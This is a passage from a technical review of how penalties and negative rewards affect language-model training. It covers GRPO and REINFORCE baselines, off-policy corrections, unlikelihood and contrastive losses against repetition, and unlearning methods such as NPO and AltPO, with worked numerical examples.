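In a more informative experiment, YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems and let only one kind of token contribute to each run. They divided tokens by whether the answer containing them had scored above or below average and whether their probability was above or below *C*.

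| Tokens that contributed | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likely tokens in poor answers (penalty) | rose | collapsed into random text |
| Unlikely tokens in poor answers (penalty) | fell | often improved early, then became confident and repetitive |
| Likely tokens in good answers (reinforcement) | fell | stable, but soon stopped improving |
| Unlikely tokens in good answers (reinforcement) | rose | collapsed into random text |

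The second row is what squeezing predicts. The first shows a different failure: penalties break up the model's main patterns of output, and the probability scatters. Penalising both kinds of token together made the model learn quickly and then collapse. The last row shows that reinforcement can also wreck a model if it acts only on unlikely tokens.

*R$^3$L* (2026) describes this scattering on hard problems, where nearly all the model's likely answers are wrong and the correct one is so rare that the model almost never samples it. Penalties make the likely answers less probable, but nothing directs the freed probability to the correct one, so it spreads over the vocabulary. The paper concludes that entropy keeps rising, but this holds only while the penalised answers remain common. In the example of repeated penalties on A, entropy rises from 1.03 to 1.15 with the first penalty but falls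 to 0.55 by the fourth.

Scattering and squeezing can happen together. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single penalty makes the remaining alternatives less even among themselves, unless they start out equal. After the first penalty on A, for instance, the whole distribution is more spread out, but B has gone from 2.5 times as likely as C to 2.9 times. Stronger penalties increase the effect.

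Yeo and colleagues used this to decide where in a wrong answer to apply the penalty. They took wrong answers from two models, cut each one off at a point where the model had been either confident or uncertain, and had the model finish it again 64 times. The smaller model's new endings were correct 7% of the time from the confident points and 16% from the uncertain ones. For the larger model, the figures were 3% and 16%. At uncertain points, the model still had good alternatives that a strong penalty might suppress.

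Their training method therefore penalises confident mistakes more and uncertain ones less. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the smaller model originally solved 13 within 32 attempts. It solved 10 after training with GRPO and 16 after training with the new method. Gains were much smaller for models that had already learned to reason at length. The method also gives more reinforcement to uncertain steps in correct answers, so the gentler penalties account for only part of the improvement.

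## When is a negative reward a penalty?

Whether a reward makes an output more or less likely depends on the reward's sign after the training method subtracts its baseline, so a reward of −1 can make an output more likely and a reward of 0 can make one less likely. The effect also depends on whether the current model or an older one generated the output.

### Adding a constant to every reward

REINFORCE, the method behind most reinforcement learning for language models, samples an answer *y*, finds the change to the model's weights that would raise ln π(*y*), and multiplies that change by the reward. Here π(*y*) is the model's probability for the answer. Averaged over the model's own samples, the unmultiplied change is zero:

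$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Here ∇ means the rate of change as the weights vary. The first step uses the identity ∇ ln π = ∇π / π, and the last uses the fact that probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are.

If the same four answers, with probabilities of 0.60 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.05 for D, all earn a reward of 1, the average change in each logit is zero. For example, a quarter of the samples are B, and each of those raises B's logit by 0.75, while each of the other samples lowers it by 0.25.

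When a model trains on its own fresh samples, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected update, because the constant is multiplied by a term that averages to zero. Rewards of 1 and 0, 0 and −1, or −99 and −100 therefore all have the same expected effect.

The constant does affect the noise. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes a simple baseline, the moving average of all rewards so far. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the average reward is the least noisy baseline only if right and wrong answers move the model about equally. If B is correct in the four-answer example and earns 1, the average reward is 0.25 but the least noisy baseline is 0.41.

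### Subtracting the group's average

GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, write the core of the update for *K* answers as:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y_i)$$

GRPO normally also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten makes no difference either.

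| Rewards in a group of four | Average | Left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −5, −5, −8 | −5 | +3, 0, 0, −3 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

None of these rewards is positive, but training still reinforces the best answer in the first group, which may be a bad one. The second group produces no update, so a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. Without the subtraction, training would penalize all four of those failures.

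Some methods subtract one average for the whole batch of prompts. *BASIS* (2026) describes a version called REINFORCE++ and warns that the shared average can be a poor estimate for any particular prompt. Suppose a batch contains an easy problem that the model solves in all four attempts and a hard one that it fails in all four. With rewards of 1 and 0, the batch average is 0.5, so each failure on the hard problem gets −0.5, which is a penalty even though all four attempts failed equally.

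### Penalising every wrong answer equals rewarding every right one

Let *p* be the probability that the model answers correctly. Let *S* be the average of ∇ ln π over its right answers and *F* the average over its wrong ones. Because the overall average is zero:

$$pS + (1-p)F = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad pS = -(1-p)F$$

The left side of the second equation is the expected update from giving right answers a reward of 1 and ignoring wrong ones. The right side is the expected update from giving wrong answers a reward of −1 and ignoring right ones. Decugis and colleagues use this equality to compare more than twenty ways of weighting rewards.

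The table checks this on the four answers, of which B is correct. Each row shows how one kind of sample changes the logits, and the averages weight each change by how often that kind of sample occurs.

| Sample | How often | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, penalised | 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| C, penalised | 0.10 | +0.60 | +0.25 | −0.90 | +0.05 |
| D, penalised | 0.05 | +0.60 | +0.25 | +0.10 | −0.95 |
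| **Average, penalties only** | | −0.15 | +0.1875 | −0.025 | −0.0125 |
| B, reinforced | 0.25 | −0.60 | +0.75 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| **Average, reinforcement only** | | −0.15 | +0.1875 | −0.025 | −0.0125 |

Either average raises B's probability from 0.25 to 0.31. A penalty on D alone would lower B's probability, but the model samples D only 5% of the time, so the far more common penalties on A outweigh it.

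This is a strong reason to doubt that penalties are inherently uninformative. But it can't be the full explanation, because Zhu and colleagues' model lost much more variety when trained only on right answers than when trained only on wrong ones.

### What the average leaves out

The equality holds only on average over endless samples, and real training uses few. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1%. On average, either method raises its logit by about 0.01 per sample. Under reinforcement alone, one sample in a hundred raises it by 0.99 and the rest leave it unchanged. Under penalties alone, 99 samples in a hundred raise it by 0.01 each, but they also move the logits of wrong answers by much more. Those larger movements cancel only over many samples, and the model keeps changing in the meantime.

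Training collapsed when Hu and colleagues used rewards of 0 and −1. Noise is a plausible reason, since the expected update was the same as with rewards of 1 and 0, at least at the start. The average training reward stayed near −1, meaning the model got the one problem it was trained on wrong almost every time. Hu and colleagues say that simpler learning problems are almost unaffected by such a shift in rewards.

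Reinforcement alone also reduced test accuracy when the model initially solved the training problem less than 5% of the time. Rewards of 1 and 0 taught it that problem, but its test accuracy eventually fell below its starting level. A GRPO-style advantage prevented the drop in two of five runs with a Llama model and three of five with a Qwen model.

The optimiser, the program that turns these directions into changes to the weights, can also break the equality. A token that the model never samples still moves a little, up after each penalty and down after each reinforcement, in proportion to its tiny probability. These movements cancel if the advantages sum to zero, and with plain gradient descent the net movement is negligible even if they don't. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each weight's update by the size of its recent updates. Decugis and colleagues show that it can therefore move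 all the unsampled tokens by about the same amount, however unlikely they are. When the advantages are mostly negative, thousands of irrelevant tokens become more likely together.

They tested this by dividing the negative advantages by a number δ, so that a δ below 1 strengthens the penalties. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems. Strengthening the penalties raised entropy, and strengthening reinforcement lowered it until the model memorised a few solutions. When the penalties were too strong, the smaller model's updates collapsed towards a single direction that had little to do with the prompt. A moderate bias towards penalties still helped, and they used a δ of 0.3 or 0.5 for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger one. They advise starting without a bias and adding a moderate one towards penalties only if entropy collapses. The effect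 of penalties on entropy may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues' failure-only training kept its entropy, though their experiment didn't isolate the optimiser.

Clipping also limits how far an output's probability can move when PPO and GRPO make several updates from one batch, as they often do. With the usual setting of 0.2, a penalty stops acting once the output has lost a fifth of its probability, and reinforcement stops once the output has gained a fifth. In the four-answer example, reinforcement of B would stop at 0.30, while penalties on A would continue until A fell to 0.48. By then B would have passed 0.30, so penalties would shift the probabilities further than reinforcement would with the same batch. Yao and colleagues conclude that clipping matters much more to GRPO's stability than the correction for outdated samples does.

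### Training on an older model's answers

Those repeated updates also make the batch slightly out of date. Larger training systems generate answers on some machines and update the model on others, so the answers always come from an earlier version of the model. Some researchers reuse a fixed collection of answers throughout training.

Let μ be the policy that wrote the answers. The average of ∇ ln π over its samples is no longer zero. For the logit of answer *j*, it is:

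$$\mu_j - \pi_j$$

When a different policy generated the training data, adding a positive constant to every reward pulls the model towards that policy, and adding a negative constant pushes it away. Changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 subtracts 1 from each, so it pushes the model away.

Suppose B is still correct and the answers come from a model with the original probabilities, but the model in training gives A 90% of the time, B 5%, C 3% and D 2%.

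| Training signal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce every right answer | −0.225 | +0.2375 | −0.0075 | −0.005 |
| Penalise every wrong answer | +0.075 | +0.0375 | −0.0775 | −0.035 |

Reinforcement corrects the model, but the penalties make the wrong answer, A, slightly more likely, even though they target A most often. The older model wrote A only 60% of the time, so the penalties on A are too rare to offset the probability it gains from penalties on all the other answers.

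Penalties on old data also never stop changing the logits. Once the model in training always answers B, reinforcing B has no further effect, but penalising the old wrong answers still changes the logits by −0.60, +0.75, −0.10 and −0.05 every time. This is harmless if the model is only a table of four logits, since B already has all the probability. But a neural network uses the same weights for many other prompts, so pushing some logits ever lower can ruin its answers to those prompts.

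*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the objective. With rewards of 1 and −1, plain REINFORCE on old data raises the log-likelihood of good answers and lowers that of bad ones. A good answer's log-likelihood can't rise above zero, but a bad answer's can fall without limit. Sampling fresh answers from the current model avoids this because very unlikely answers are rarely sampled, and so are rarely pushed down further.

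The test used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a standard benchmark, and then trained on all the answers in one pass. With plain REINFORCE, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's outputs didn't contain the phrase that introduces the final answer. PPO made little progress because most of the answers soon fell outside its clipping range.

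The remedy keeps reinforcement at full strength but multiplies each penalty by an importance weight, which is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when sampled, capped at 1. If an answer's probability has fallen from 5% to 0.5%, its penalty shrinks to a tenth. Training with this weight remained stable and beat training on the right answers alone, so the old mistakes were useful for training.

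Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline and found the highest accuracy when right answers carried about 10–20% of the total weight and penalized wrong answers carried the rest. For example, with rewards of 1 and −1 and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, subtracting a baseline of 0.8 leaves +0.2 for each right answer and −1.8 for each wrong one, so right answers carry 10% of the weight. In another experiment, with repeated rounds of training, they kept only the first correct answer to each problem and filled the rest of the data with wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling.

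### Lowering the baseline

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, adjusted the baseline instead of weakening the penalties. With rewards of 1 and 0, the model learns only from successes if the baseline is 0 and only from mistakes if it is 1. They proved that, in a simple softmax model with fixed data, the outcome changes abruptly when the baseline reaches the average reward in the data. Below that average, the model settles on a policy that doesn't depend on where it started and is at least as good as the policy that generated the data. At the average, it usually ends up with a single answer. Above it, the final answer can depend on the starting point, as it did for the model stuck on A.

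The single answer needn't be the best one. At the average, the winner is the answer with the largest value of:

$$\mu(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

Suppose a common answer makes up 30% of the data and has a reward of 0.8, a better answer makes up 5% and has a reward of 1, and all other answers have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.29. Multiplying each answer's share of the data by the amount its reward exceeds the average gives 0.153 for the common answer and 0.036 for the better one, so training converges on the common answer.

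Arnal and colleagues first tested the theorem on a choice among 100 options with random rewards. The average reward in the data was about 0.54, and the model went from keeping many options to keeping one as the baseline crossed that value.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH with rewards of 1 and −1. A copy of the model, updated only every 250 steps, wrote eight answers per problem. All seven runs collapsed when the baseline was the average reward for a problem's eight answers. Seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower were more stable. Qwen 2.5 3B showed a similar pattern, and with both models, baselines further above the average caused faster collapse.

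If half the answers in a group are right, lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes the advantages from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9. In a group of eight wrong answers, which would otherwise produce no update, each answer gets an advantage of 0.1 and is slightly reinforced. The lower baseline makes training more stable because the model imitates its data a little, mistakes included. With too low a baseline, the model would learn very little. In the four-answer example with rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of −1 would leave the model giving B only 40% of the time and A 48%.

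*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account of why the average is the tipping point. It compares the total of the positive advantages in a fixed dataset with the total of the negative ones. If the positive total is larger, penalties can move the model further than reinforcement alone would, and the model can still settle. The extra distance grows with ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the negative total divided by the positive one. This factor is 1 at ρ = 0.5 and 9 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 the model drifts without settling, and above 1 it has no stable resting point. Subtracting the average makes the two totals equal, so ρ is 1 and the model drifts.

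This seems to contradict Le Roux and colleagues, whose best results came with far more negative weight than positive. Their penalties, however, faded as the penalized answers became rare. Huo and colleagues also recommend keeping penalties at full strength until an answer's probability falls below a threshold, then weakening them exponentially. They prove, for a simple continuous model, that this eventually pulls the policy back for any fixed ratio of negative to positive weight. All these results assume fixed data, so frequent resampling could stabilize a training run that would otherwise drift.

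### Which corrections leave the best policy alone?

A training method should at least not change a model that is already as good as it can be. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026), a theoretical analysis, shows that within a broad class of updates on old data, only two kinds can meet this condition.

One method multiplies every update by an uncapped importance weight for the whole answer. This recovers the expected update that fresh samples would give, but a few answers can have far more influence than the rest because the weight is a product over all the tokens. For a 1,000-token answer, the weight is about 21,000 if each token has become 1% more likely, and about 0.00004 if each has become 1% less likely.

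Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, watched this happen even with the weights capped at 8. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on MATH, using answers up to ten updates old, and tracked the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Eight answers count as eight if their weights *w* are equal, but as only about 1.2 if one has a weight of 8 and the other seven have 0.1. In the training run, this number fell before accuracy did. Huang and colleagues responded by taking smaller steps when the number was low and choosing a baseline that accounts for the weights. Training then remained stable with answers up to 128 updates old. On a tool-use task, training with these changes matched the accuracy of ordinary training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

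The other kind of update adds KL regularisation, which charges the model for moving away from a reference copy. An answer's adjusted reward becomes:

$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

When a wrong answer becomes rarer than it was in the reference copy, the second term becomes a bonus. Suppose the reference copy has the original four probabilities, rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The best policy under this objective gives B 71% of the time and A 23%, and every answer's adjusted reward is 0.48. Subtracting the average leaves zero for each, so training stops, whichever model generated the answers. The drawback is that the model still gives A nearly a quarter of the time. A smaller β would reduce that share but also weaken the restraint.

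Cao and colleagues also explain that lowering the baseline by δ is the same as adding δ times ordinary imitation of the data, as Yao and colleagues had noted a year earlier. Combined with KL regularisation, this imitation makes the method cautious about answers that the data barely covers. With the group average alone as the baseline, their guarantee requires data that covers every policy the model might learn. With the lower baseline and enough data, they can guarantee a result nearly as good as any policy that the data does cover. This guarantee doesn't apply directly to Arnal and colleagues' runs, which had no KL term. It also requires δ to shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts, whereas Arnal and colleagues suggest a fixed 0.1.

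## Can a model be trained on lists of outputs to avoid?

Since 2019, researchers have penalised listed text mainly to stop models from repeating themselves or to make them forget particular facts. Penalties against repetition worked fairly well from the start, but penalties meant to cause forgetting often left the model producing gibberish. The losses used for the two purposes differ in how strongly they push down the probability of text that is already unlikely. This matters because training can keep penalising a fixed list long after the model has stopped producing anything on it, as can happen with old samples in reinforcement learning. The methods also differ in what they reinforced alongside the penalties.

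### Repetition and the unlikelihood loss

Language models of 2019 tended to repeat themselves if they always chose the most probable next word. When Welleck and colleagues had a model continue a passage about a song in several languages, it named a few languages and then wrote "Portuguese" over and over. The model favored repetition even when it only had to predict the next word of articles people had written. Its top guess was among the previous 128 words 62% of the time, but the real next word was among them only 49% of the time.

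The unlikelihood loss penalises listed words through the term −log(1 − *p*), and Welleck and colleagues made the list in two ways. The basic list contained the words already in the passage. This is crude, because good writers constantly reuse words and "the" is nearly always on the list. For the second list, the model wrote 100 words after a 50-word opening, and training penalised the words in any phrase it had repeated, so the list contained only repetitions that the current model had produced.

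| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Different words used | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 44.2% | 10,800 | 25.6 |
| With penalties on words already in the passage | 28.3% | 13,200 | 26.9 |
| With penalties on the model's own repeated phrases | 13.7% | 13,100 | 25.4 |
| With both | 5.8% | 15,400 | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 19,800 | – |

Repetition fell a lot and perplexity hardly changed. Crowdworkers comparing continuations preferred the model trained with both penalties to the ordinary one 82% of the time. They preferred the model trained with only the penalty on words already in the passage 57% of the time, which could be chance.

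In all of these runs, training also reinforced an alternative. Each penalty on words from the passage came with an ordinary update that raised the probability of the true next word. The penalties on the model's own phrases came in a short final stage of 1,500 updates, and about half of those updates were either ordinary training or the first kind of penalty, which also includes ordinary training. The results therefore support using penalties to correct a model that is still learning from good text.

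### Copying, common words and contradictions

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied the same loss to other faults in chatbots, again alongside ordinary training. On a task requiring long answers to questions, repeated phrases fell from 61.7% to 5.5%, compared with 1.0% in human answers. Perplexity rose only from 21.0 to 21.4.

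Penalising one fault sometimes made another worse. In a task where the model read an encyclopedia passage before replying, penalising copying from the passage reduced it from 44% of phrases to 23%, but the model's repetition of its own phrases rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalising both faults together reduced both, though copying fell less than when it was penalised alone.

Li and colleagues also penalised words that the model used more often than people do. With the strongest penalty, the most common words fell from 49.1% of the model's output to 39.9%, almost exactly the human figure of 40.0%. But too much of the freed probability went to moderately common words, which rose to 33.9%, past the human 30.0%, while the rarest words reached only 7.3% instead of 10.0%. Perplexity worsened from 11.4 to 14.4, a much larger increase than in the repetition experiments.

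The most useful extension aimed to reduce contradictions. Given the statement that someone doesn't like running, the original model gave "I love running" a higher probability than "I despise running". Li and colleagues trained the model normally on consistent pairs of sentences and penalised contradictory ones. The retrained model gave a neutral sentence a higher probability than a contradictory one 78% of the time, up from 18%. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose from 11.4 to 11.9.

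### Comparing the bad word with a better one

*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* argues that the unlikelihood loss lowers a repeated word's probability without comparing it with that of the correct word. Suppose a model gives the words A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. A is a repetition, C is the correct next word, and the other two are irrelevant. The table shows one update, with the same oversized step as in the earlier examples.

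| Update | A (repeat) | B | C (true) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Unlikelihood penalty alone | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary training alone | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary training and unlikelihood | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary training and contrastive loss | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

On its own, the penalty makes B the most likely word, because B was already the most likely alternative to A. Ordinary training corrects this by making C more likely. Adding the penalty to ordinary training suppresses A further, but B gains more than C does, which is the paper's criticism of the penalty.

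The contrastive loss in the last row is:

$$\ln\left(1+e^{\,z_A-z_C}\right)$$

It depends only on the gap between the logits of A and C, so it pushes A's logit down and C's up by equal amounts and does not directly change those of B or D.

The paper tested this on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Repeated four-word sequences fell from 50.9% to 14.4% with both kinds of unlikelihood penalty and to 0.8% with the contrastive loss, compared with 1.1% in human text. Perplexity on long passages was about the same for all the methods, but on 50-token passages it was 26.0 for the ordinary model, 27.4 with unlikelihood and 64.0 with the contrastive loss. The paper attributes the increase to testing on shorter passages than the model trained on, but the same mismatch raised the unlikelihood model's perplexity much less.

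When people compared continuations from the two models, with the very repetitive ones removed, they preferred the contrastive model 48% of the time and the unlikelihood model 43%, which is no clear difference. The unlikelihood model needed a lower learning rate, because at the usual one it wrote ungrammatical repetitions. Its probabilities became very spread out towards the end of a passage, so each word it chose was only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

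Lin, Han and Joty (2021) argue in *Straight to the Gradient* that unlikelihood training will lower the probability of the true word if the repeated word has more than half the probability. This is wrong because training minimizes the loss, and their argument assumes it minimizes the gradient. In the example, the repeated word A has a probability of 0.60, and the penalty increases the upward push on the true word C's logit from 0.90 to 1.05. Their measurements are more worrying, since perplexity rose from 13.2 to 16.1 in their unlikelihood runs.

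The contrastive loss requires the right word, and many lists don't provide one. An insult, for example, doesn't come with a polite replacement for each rude word. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, solved this by sampling an alternative from the model's most likely words, excluding the penalised one. They trained a 400-million-parameter chatbot on good and bad replies and tested it on toxic messages and on conversations where it might contradict itself.

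| Training | Safe replies | Replies without contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated on the model's own labelled replies | 99.9% | 96.5% |

Responses to ordinary messages matched human replies about as well as before, or slightly better. The 99.9% figure is slightly inflated because the same classifier labelled the extra training replies and scored the final test, though the method also did better on a separate toxicity detector. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model can already suggest a reasonable alternative. If all its likely words are bad, the loss will reinforce one of them.

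### Gradient ascent and catastrophic collapse

In unlearning, researchers start with a trained model and some text it should no longer know, called the forget set. The text might be private, copyrighted, or useful for building a weapon. The surest method is to train a new model without the forget set, but this is usually too expensive, so researchers try to change the existing model to behave like one trained without it.

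Training normally makes a text more likely by reducing −log *p*. Gradient ascent does the reverse, increasing −log *p* on the forget set (the outputs to avoid). This has no natural stopping point, since a probability can always get closer to zero.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tried gradient ascent alone. The model briefly became more like one that had never seen the forget set, then less like one. Its general ability quickly dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

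The unlikelihood loss is much less prone to this because it pushes differently on a token that is already rare. A token's probability changes with its own logit at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying that by the rate at which each loss changes with *p* gives the downward push on the logit:

$$\text{unlikelihood: } \frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p)=p \qquad\qquad \text{gradient ascent: } \frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p)=1-p$$

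| Probability of the penalised token | Unlikelihood push | Gradient-ascent push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

At a probability of 0.01, gradient ascent pushes 99 times as hard. Its push also grows as the probability falls. A model that has memorised a text gives most of its tokens a probability near 1, so the first updates are small, and the push is close to its maximum by the time the model no longer reproduces the text. Zhang and colleagues point out that each later step can move the model by a roughly constant amount, so its distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps.

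### A penalty that fades

Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' remedy. They took the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO) and removed the preferred answer. For an answer *y* in the forget set, the loss is:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before unlearning, and β is a setting that the researcher chooses. The resulting update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight:

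$$W=\frac{2\,\pi(y)^{\beta}}{\pi(y)^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta}}$$

At the start, the two models give the answer the same probability and *W* is 1, so the first NPO update is the same as gradient ascent. With β = 1, *W* falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. A smaller β makes the penalty fade later, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

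If each of an answer's 50 tokens becomes half as likely, the whole answer becomes about 10<sup>15</sup> times less likely. NPO's weight on that answer would then be practically zero with β = 1, but still 0.06 with β = 0.1. The unlikelihood loss also fades, but its strength depends on a token's current probability, whereas NPO's weight depends on how far the answer's probability has fallen. An answer that was rare to begin with therefore still gets NPO's full weight at first.

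Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple two-class model whose forgotten examples hardly overlap, the distance from the original model grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO. Training ten times as long moves the model about ten times as far under gradient ascent, while under NPO it eventually adds only a roughly fixed distance. NPO only delays the problem, because the distance never stops growing.

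The main test was TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was first trained on all the authors and then had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The score for forgetting is the *p*-value of a statistical test for a difference between this model and one never trained on the forgotten authors, and a value above 0.05 counts as success. This is a weak standard, since failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none.

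When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the other authors passed and kept most of the model's general ability. Zhang and colleagues later made this combination work for forgetting 90% of the authors by giving the ordinary training twelve times the weight of the penalty.

Ordinary training on the retained authors also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training preserves the usual form of an answer, so the model can reply fluently but with the wrong facts about a forgotten author, as a model that had never seen that author would. NPO's best results came with a good deal of reinforcement, although it is often described as learning from negative examples only.

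### Giving the model something else to say

That reinforcement covers only the retained authors. For the forgotten authors, NPO lowers the probability of the old answers without reinforcing new ones. One alternative is to train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about them, but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tended to give that answer to common-sense questions.

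Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used more specific replacements. Their method, AltPO, has the model itself write five plausible but false answers to each question about a forgotten author, then applies the DPO loss with the false answers as preferred and the true one as rejected. GPT-4o mini, another language model, judged whether each reply about the forgotten authors made sense and fitted the question. The table gives results for forgetting 10% of the authors.

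| Training | Forgetting (above 0.05 passes) | Retained ability | Sensible replies about forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | below 0.001 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent and retained authors | below 0.001 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| NPO and retained authors | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know", penalty and retained authors | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
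| False answers and retained authors, no penalty | below 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| AltPO (false answers, penalty and retained authors) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| New model trained without the authors | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The third row is the clearest evidence that reinforcement mainly protects what it covers. The model kept its general ability, but almost none of its replies about the forgotten authors made sense. A test of general ability alone would have missed this. NPO had the same problem to a lesser degree. Mekala and colleagues scored its replies 0.20 for making sense in their main comparison and 0.52 in a later one, both well below AltPO's.

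Gradient ascent's 0.97 is misleading, because the model it produced was still easy to tell apart from one that had never seen the authors. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only 16% of the model's replies made sense.

Training on replacement answers without a penalty also failed. The model learned the false answers, but the true ones remained too likely for it to pass the test. It therefore needed the penalty to forget the true answers on this benchmark, and the replacement answers to reply coherently.

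"I don't know" worked less well than the false answers, although training paired both with a penalty. Mekala and colleagues argue that "I don't know" is very different from anything the model would have said, so training has to change the model more. This explanation is plausible and fits the models' tendency to say they don't know in response to too many questions.

AltPO's drawback is that it trains the model to state falsehoods, so a developer who wants the model to admit ignorance would need another stage of training. Mekala and colleagues used several false answers per question, partly so that the model wouldn't become confident in any of them. With one, two, five and ten false answers, the forgetting scores were 0.06, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.25. All four pass, and the drop between five and ten answers suggests that differences between passing scores are too noisy to rank methods by.

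### Unlearning in 2025 and 2026

Fading penalties and replacement answers are now standard tools. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compares methods including NPO, "I don't know" training and AltPO. Plain gradient ascent is now used mostly as a baseline or in modified forms. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one modified form, which mixes each example to be forgotten with several constructed normal ones. It beat plain gradient ascent on every measure in the paper.

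Later work has found more faults in NPO. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues ran it on TOFU for ten passes in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) and saw general ability fall from 0.76 to 0.11. They attributed the drop to NPO penalising ordinary words in the answers to be forgotten. To forget where an author was born, a model needs to lose only the name of the city, but NPO also penalises "was born in".

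Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT pick out the private words and penalised only those. General ability still fell by 74%, because the ordinary words also became less likely. Training the model to keep producing the ordinary words slowed the decline considerably. They then replaced NPO's penalty with one on the logits of the private words. This penalty falls only if those logits fall, whereas a penalty on probability can also fall if every other logit rises. With both changes, the model kept most of its ability and forgot the private words roughly as well as it did under NPO.

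The model may also forget the wording but keep the fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) sampled many answers from a model before unlearning and tracked their probabilities afterwards. At first, both gradient ascent and NPO raised the probability of the most likely alternatives, which were mostly rephrasings of the forgotten answer. Gradient ascent eventually removed the rephrasings too, along with much else, while NPO left them in place. This is the squeezing effect again, and here it defeats the purpose of the training, even though the model would pass a test that checks only for the original wording.

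Training on replacement answers can hide knowledge in a similar way. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared twelve methods for removing hazardous knowledge from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Models trained to reject questions scored higher on multiple-choice tests of that knowledge than models trained with the other methods. A model can learn to write refusals without changing which of four options it assigns the highest probability.

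*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) criticises NPO for not specifying exactly what the model should forget. It also criticises RMU, a popular method that scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text, for giving no guidance on how the model should respond afterwards. Mekala and colleagues had already criticised NPO for giving no such guidance.

### Does the forgotten material come back?

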